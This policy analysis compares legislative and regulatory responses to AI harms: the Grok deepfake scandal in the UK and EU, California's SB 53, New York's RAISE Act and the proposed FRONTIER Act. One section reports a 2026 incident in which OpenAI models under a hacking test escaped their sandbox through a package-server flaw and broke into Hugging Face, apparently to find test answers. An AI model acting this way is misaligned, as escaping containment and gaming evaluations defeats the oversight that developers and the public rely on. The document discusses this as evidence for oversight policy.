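Britain's quickest legal step was to bring into force an offence that Parliament had already passed. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament often lets ministers choose when part of an Act takes effect, and they had not set a date for this part. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* recounts that some critics were already accusing the government of delay when the scandal prompted it to act.

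The government announced on 12 January that it would bring the offence into force. It did so 25 days later, on 6 February, through the regulations listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Such regulations normally need no vote, because Parliament has already approved the offence itself. The offence took effect a year and a day after the House of Lords agreed to the amendment on 5 February 2025. For about eight months of that year, the text was finished but had no start date.

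The offence covers the person who makes or requests a picture. It doesn't apply to pictures made in January or require X to redesign Grok. The government therefore also decided to make creating and requesting such images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social networks and search engines. Hanson and Levitt (2026) write in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that platforms must take measures to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to a priority offence, which is more than the Act requires for other illegal content.

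### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The Crime and Policing Bill had been before Parliament since February 2025 and was in the House of Lords when the scandal broke. It already covered subjects from antisocial behaviour to terrorism, so ministers could add clauses to it instead of introducing a new one. It became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave 29 June as the day it would take effect, 175 days after the AI Forensics analysis. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists the rules on image generators and takedowns among those changes.

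Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for generating such images. This ban on "nudification" tools wasn't purely a response to Grok. Hanson and Levitt, the ministers handling the bill in the Lords, pointed out that the government had announced it in its December 2025 strategy on violence against women.

The Act also creates an offence of supplying an AI chatbot that produces certain forbidden content, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. Another change makes companies criminally liable for any crime a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, a rule that previously covered only certain economic crimes. These provisions expose the companies that build and run such tools to prosecution, whereas the offence that took effect in February is aimed mainly at users.

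Platforms must also remove intimate images shared without consent as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after a report, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The two Houses settled the wording on 16 April. It requires "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A platform could therefore miss the deadline for one victim and still comply if its system is generally sound.

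The peer who first proposed a 48-hour limit wanted companies to face consequences for each image they failed to remove. In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, she complains that the government's version "represents very little change", because the law already required platforms to remove such content swiftly. A duty based on systems is easier for Ofcom to supervise across millions of reports, but it protects individual victims less.

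### The power to change the Online Safety Act by regulation

When the scandal broke, it was unclear how much of Grok the Online Safety Act covered. The Act's main duties apply to search engines and to services where users encounter one another's content. A picture that Grok posts on X falls within the Act, but a private conversation with a chatbot may not. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom warned that the law limited what it could do about standalone chatbots.

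The government asked for a power to add the missing duties later instead of writing them all into the bill. The Crime and Policing Act lets the Technology Secretary make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or assist priority offences. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, noted that the power as proposed would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for either of these purposes. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after the king's claim that he could legislate by proclamation.

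Ministers use such a power by laying regulations before Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them, usually within 40 days. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) proposed the affirmative procedure for a similar power over online pornography. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* describes the AI power as leaving Parliament with a yes-or-no vote. Members can debate the regulations but cannot amend them, so they must accept or reject the whole package. Parliament very rarely rejects regulations, and the House of Commons last did so in 1979.

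Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Tech Policy Press that the change amounted to "a third of the Online Safety Act". In the Lords on 18 March, according to Parallel Parliament, a crossbench peer spoke of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10". The peer also complained that regulations often arrive without an impact assessment or a useful explanation. Members who cannot amend a text need good information to decide whether to reject it.

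The government also has a reasonable case. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and within about two years a product had exposed a gap in it. Another gap may appear when no suitable bill is before Parliament. The power can also add new duties, which the EU's delegated acts cannot do. But a power to amend any provision removes the protection that Schrepel's layered laws would give to core definitions and rights. Parliament could have kept most of the speed by letting ministers extend existing duties to chatbots while requiring a new Act to change those definitions and rights.

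### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU also used a bill already in progress, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Michael McNamara, who steered the bill through the European Parliament, led the effort to add a ban on nudification, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Negotiators agreed on the bill in May, and the Parliament and the Council approved it in June.

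The Omnibus moved quickly because of its August deadline. Legislators could also add the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which already listed prohibited practices with penalties attached. The Commission couldn't have added to this list by delegated act, so without the Omnibus it would have had to propose a separate law.

According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban prohibits providers from selling or supplying a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits them from supplying a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, and the provider must respond when it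 learns that people are getting around them. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

This wording reduces the risk of premature lock-in. It defines the forbidden result and leaves the choice of filters and training methods open, so legislators needn't amend the law when better filters appear. An authority or researcher can test for a violation by repeating a set of requests. The recitals expressly allow testers to generate abuse material when checking compliance, if national law permits it.

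The definition of the result is much less flexible. For images of adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, and so would exclude most pictures produced by "put her in a bikini", the request that became typical of the scandal. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws focused on explicit content miss this kind of humiliation, including pictures that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The narrow definition protects clothes-fitting apps and art and makes the ban easier to defend in court, but it also leaves out much of what AI Forensics had measured.

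The ban began to apply on 2 December, 147 days after it became law. The Commission had only just published draft guidelines, and the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). Research for Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first afternoon (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, but the site operators had five months' notice and faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing these tools from spreading.

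### The investigations of X and Grok

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January, a week after the AI Forensics analysis. It demanded documents from X and announced tests of Grok from its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let X respond in full before it decides. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice as of its last published update on 14 October, 275 days into the case.

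Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content in that update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes open pornography on X, and X had fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom raised it. The investigation therefore made X safer in one respect without a formal decision, although Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports.

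Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that this court process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (Griffiths, 2026). Even an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself. The letter also reports that Ofcom has imposed 31 online safety fines worth more than £7 million, of which companies have paid £135,000, or about 2%. Most of the fined services are small and based abroad, and Ofcom expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

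The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Its investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still pending on 3 December. That day Vergnolle, who studied how closely X and Grok are connected, reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its reports and that the Commission should say so clearly. AI Forensics found that the Digital Services Act did not cover the standalone Grok website and app in January. The Commission couldn't have used its AI Act powers over model providers then either, because those powers began only in August.

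French authorities opened an investigation of Grok on 2 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, followed, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. *X’s Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that none of the investigations of Grok had finished by 11 May. Brazil's privacy regulator then expected preliminary findings by June.

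### Whether lawmaking outran enforcement

The dates support the claim in Figueiredo's title. Britain had a new offence in force within 32 days and a new Act within 114, while Ofcom and the Commission each spent most of the year gathering evidence.

However, this compares the start of a law with the end of an investigation. A new offence protects people only if it deters offenders or if the police and prosecutors use it, and on its first day the EU ban had hardly changed which sites were available. Counting from 5 January also leaves out most of the legislative work. The Crime and Policing Act took 14 months from its introduction, and the Omnibus took more than seven months from the Commission's proposal.

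Legislators and regulators also had to establish different things. Members of Parliament could see from public evidence that people were making these images and that the law had gaps. Ofcom has to prove that a particular company's systems fell short of its legal duties, and the company has a right to respond. A legislature doesn't have to prove this because it isn't punishing anyone for past conduct.

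The fastest binding measures used powers that governments already had. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok a week after the AI Forensics analysis. X made its own changes within ten days, before any new British or EU rule applied, so those rules taking effect cannot explain the fall in sexualised images by 13 January. It is hard to say what persuaded X, because public anger, the blocks, the new investigations and the threat of legislation all came at once. Lawmaking was faster than formal enforcement, and pressure on the company was faster than both. Pressure was less reliable, though, since users could still make sexualised images on 20 January.

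### Dangers that are harder to see

Grok's images were unusually good evidence for legislators. They were public, the victims could identify themselves, and politicians could understand the harm without technical training. Hardly anyone defended the practice, and the remedy was fairly clear because other companies already used filters. Part of Britain's response was also ready, because it had already planned to ban nudification tools.

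A model that can help someone make a biological weapon offers little of this. The evidence is test results that only a few specialists can judge, and publishing the details could help an attacker. The developer may argue, as Anthropic did in June, that weaker models give the same help. Nobody has yet suffered harm that a member of parliament can point to. Legislators might wait for better proof, or pass a broad ban they don't understand well. Vergnolle sees a similar problem for enforcement, asking what regulators can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if they struggle with child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal.

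Parts of the legal design could work for other AI risks. The EU's test of a foreseeable and reproducible result without adequate safeguards would make sense for help with cyberattacks, though testers would have to keep their requests secret and agree on how much help is too much. The British power to amend the Online Safety Act would be harder to apply. It could perhaps cover a chatbot that helps plan a terrorist attack, because terrorism offences are on the Act's priority list, but it would be poorly suited to a model that escapes from a company's test environment, where there may be no illegal content and no user committing a crime.

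A country also can't rely on having a suitable bill in progress when a test reveals a danger. Parliament could instead pass an emergency duty for frontier models in advance and let ministers bring it into force when specified evidence appears, much as they did with the 2025 image offence. This would give legislators time to debate the duty before an emergency. But ministers left section 138 unused for about eight months because nothing obliged them to set a start date, so the law would also need to specify which test results require them to act and how soon.

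## Incident reporting and licensed auditors in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the Grok images, evidence about more dangerous capabilities usually stays inside the companies. To make some of it public or available to regulators, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as the think tank AEI describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, however, a report cannot change any company's duties until the legislature passes another law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would allow licensed private auditors to expect more of a developer as the evidence changed, and the Commerce Secretary to suspend a dangerous model.

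### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

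A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The scenarios that count include help with biological weapons, serious autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control (Fortune, 2026). The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The California Legislature also requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

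The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework, so the law mostly enforces promises the company chose to make. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. A company with a vaguer framework is harder to accuse of breaking it, and a company can also weaken its framework if it explains why. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, states in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments in the past two years.

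SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

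The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. Even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary.

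No California agency can change the law's definitions. From 2027 the Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law covers, but it can only recommend that the legislature make changes. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of California's, but it cannot add new kinds of incident to the list of reportable ones.

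### New York's RAISE Act

The original RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad test result could have blocked a release directly. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 replaced most of it with text modelled on SB 53.

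The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish a framework and reports on new models. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, about a fifth of the time California allows. Incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

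New York's office can also write regulations, so it could require more detailed reports without a new law. It would normally have to accept public comments for 60 days first. The main definitions remain in the statute, and the office cannot use regulations to restore the ban on unsafe releases that legislators removed.

### The Hugging Face attack under the two state laws

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which led to the European Commission's questions, was also the first big test of SB 53. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Their only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved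 between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to KQED, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to California. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The only other reportable category is deception, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. That exclusion might not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception of its own staff. But the Office of Emergency Services did not pursue this argument. A spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

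If the attack had injured someone and OpenAI had reported it within 15 days, the office could have forwarded the report to the governor and legislators and counted the incident in its 2027 summary. It could not have ordered OpenAI to secure its test environment or told other developers to check theirs for the same flaw. The attorney general could have sued if OpenAI had broken its own framework, but a lawsuit would not have changed what the law requires of anyone else.

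New York's law would probably not have required a report of the attack either, even if it had been in force, because the amended act largely copies California's definition of an incident. If someone had been injured, the state would have known within three days, and its office could have issued a regulation on how developers report such escapes. That is an advantage over California, though the regulation would probably have taken months.

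The attack changed policy anyway, because the companies made it public. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

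The results of Newsom's order appeared on 18 November, 125 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state report recommending that California set its own minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The report also recommends wider incident reporting, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. These are still proposals, and most would need new legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

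*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53's gradual approach. It argues that the law eases the dilemma between acting too early and too late by making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. It accepts that California must do more to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports this criticism. The law was meant to bring such evidence to officials, but the public learned of the attack from the two companies. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave outside investigators access only after they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

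### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) announced four further sponsors. The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages from June.

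The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of those below it. To enter a higher tier, a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, which apply to totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
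|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to review by a licensed independent verification organisation at least every six months |

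A developer would have to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's, but it includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its models were responsible. Because the bill does not define loss of control, OpenAI might have argued that models told to hack were doing what it had asked, although it had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

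### How an auditor can raise the standard

The yearly compliance audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The independent verification organisation (IVO) also decides whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

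This test does not list required safeguards, so the IVO can expect more when evidence shows that old safeguards do not work. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's test environment in January. In March, a rival's model escapes through a flaw in a package server, and the IVO finds that the developer uses the same kind of server. The IVO must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days of deciding that its January finding no longer holds. The developer then has seven days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. This takes at most 21 days from the IVO's decision, compared with an average of 76 days between recent model releases. Neither Congress nor the Commerce Department would have to change the law or regulations.

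The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

However, an IVO's judgement is not yet a binding rule. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the government, but it does not expressly penalise one that rejects a recommended safeguard. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. If those regulations were weak, a developer could answer every report on time and change nothing. It would still have to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment within 30 days, which might embarrass it into acting.

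The judgement also applies to only one company at a time. An IVO working for OpenAI might insist on a safeguard that Google's IVO considers unnecessary, particularly because each must weigh risks against benefits that nobody can measure precisely. The Under Secretary could spread a good practice by setting minimum requirements for every framework, but these would go through notice and comment, so the practice would reach other developers more slowly than it reached the first.

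The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in April 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise to write good technical rules and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. They therefore proposed that a government set the goals and require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators it licenses. These regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the goals, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the FRONTIER Act's IVOs to this proposal. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the verification model and takes no corporate donations, supports the bill. Hadfield also advised on California's November report.

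Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best when the government can measure results. A road safety regulator can count crashes and see which methods reduce them. There is nothing to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the Under Secretary would have to judge an IVO mainly by its methods. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring each applicant to explain how it will keep its tests up to date and by making obsolete methods a ground for revoking a licence.

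The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO. Even if that licence came as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law, which is enough time for seven new models at the recent pace.

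Commerce would need staff to run this system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill provides for the new office. King notes that the June draft gave CAISI, the department's AI testing body, a role in the system and authorised $100 million a year for it, but the FRONTIER Act does neither. He still wants Congress to fund CAISI well so that it can supply testing methods for officials and IVOs to share.

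### Suspending a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model whose development, release or internal use presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If the Secretary believed there was no time for this, the order could take effect at once, with a written explanation.

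A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose the evidence and show that it is adequate, but can choose the hearing officer, which makes the hearing less independent than a court. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

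Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. Even then, the judge would consider only whether the decision was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. To compensate, the bill requires the Secretary to state in each order its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would suffice. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained none of these.

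The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it relied substantially on that risk. But an official could cite a different danger, such as spying by a foreign government, and argue that this limit did not apply.

### Anthropic's alternative

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, so the model would stay available while the two sides argued. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion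 in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

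Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because the June order stopped it from selling its best models for 18 days on evidence that the government has never published. A court petition need not be slow, since judges can act within days in an emergency. Proof is the greater difficulty. If officials have only a troubling test result and the developer disputes it, a judge who does not have to defer to them may well decide that the risk is not imminent. Uncertainty at the start favours stopping the model under the FRONTIER Act, but leaving it on sale under Anthropic's draft.

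The draft also requires outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But they would register and certify themselves, and Hashim points out that Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Only Congress could impose stricter requirements, so the draft would lose the main advantage of a regulatory market. Hashim does consider its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

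An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they judge

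Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own IVO. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer would want an auditor that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough auditor may well be slower and more expensive, and a developer under pressure to release a model might prefer one that asks fewer questions. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI made this objection to Anthropic's draft, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

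Bullock nevertheless called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His objection has less force there, mainly because the Act licenses IVOs. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It sends its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the conclusions before officials see them. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a reason to report their doubts.

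These protections depend on officials who can recognise a poor assessment. Those officials would also find it hard to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work. The bill shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury, so victims would have little legal recourse against an auditor that was merely careless. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

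ARI would have the government carry out the assessments at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and gradually hand the work to approved firms if one develops. It also wants the government, not developers, to have the final say on safety standards. Government assessments would remove the developer's choice of auditor when experience is scarcest, but they would be hard to staff because CAISI has only about 30 people. The government could instead assign a licensed IVO to each developer and collect the IVO's fee through a levy. That would preserve outside expertise and prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would weaken the competition that King values.

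### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. King, who supports the bill, considers this a mistake because better training methods may produce the same capabilities with less computation. If a dangerous capability now takes 2 × 10^26 operations and the amount needed halves every year, a developer could reach it in two years with 5 × 10^25, half the computation threshold. That model would not be a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary could not use the emergency power to suspend it, even if a very large developer had built it.

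The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even when more efficient algorithms make smaller models dangerous. This contradicts its requirement that the Under Secretary take account of such algorithms and set thresholds that include the developers who present catastrophic risk. Allowing only increases does have two advantages. A fixed minimum assures small companies that an agency cannot start regulating them without Congress. Computation also tends to become cheaper, so a threshold that never rose might eventually cover many harmless models.

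King suggests letting the threshold rise or fall, or also covering models that score high enough on tests designated by Commerce. The second option resembles the EU's power to designate a model below its threshold and would respond more directly to an evaluation finding. Congress could protect small companies by keeping the spending minimums for the more expensive duties. King would also change those minimums so that either high revenue or high spending puts a developer in the top tier. Under the bill as written, a company could spend well over $10 billion on research and avoid IVO review because it had not yet sold anything.

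### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the reporting and audit rules.

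Supporters argue that a company should not have to file different reports on the same incident in several states, or follow state rules that conflict. The concern about duplicate reports is convincing, since California and New York already set different deadlines. But a company could satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk. A federal minimum would also remove much of the duplication while still letting states ask for more.

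Opponents worry that Congress would freeze the rules just as states are strengthening theirs. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the June draft, which proposed to override a wider range of state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. ARI would allow an override only if the federal system met minimum conditions, including mandatory standards set by the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that any override should be "surgical".

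If the override covered existing state laws, California could lose its incident reporting duty before the federal one was working. The override has no delayed start date, but the government would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. The text is unclear about whether existing laws are covered, because it forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the rules it covers but refers to "new" obligations. Congress could prevent a gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

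The bill would probably block California's recent proposal for mandatory independent testing by the state, but the state's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model falls outside the three subjects the bill reserves for the federal government. Anthropic's draft would go further and, according to Hashim, prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

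### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to sources, the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting.

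The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

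## Orders to fix a known defect in aviation and federal cybersecurity

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model until its developer fixes it, but Congress has not passed the bill. Aviation regulators have had a comparable power for decades. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a dangerous fault in one aircraft, it can order every US operator of that type to correct it, within days if necessary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue similar orders about software flaws in federal computers. The law already requires compliance with both kinds of order, so officials only have to describe the defect and the remedy.

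### Airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable rule about a fault in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must find, before issuing one, that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The type design is the drawings and specifications the FAA approved before the manufacturer could sell the aircraft. Aircraft built to the same design tend to share its faults, so evidence from one crash can justify a rule for hundreds of aircraft.

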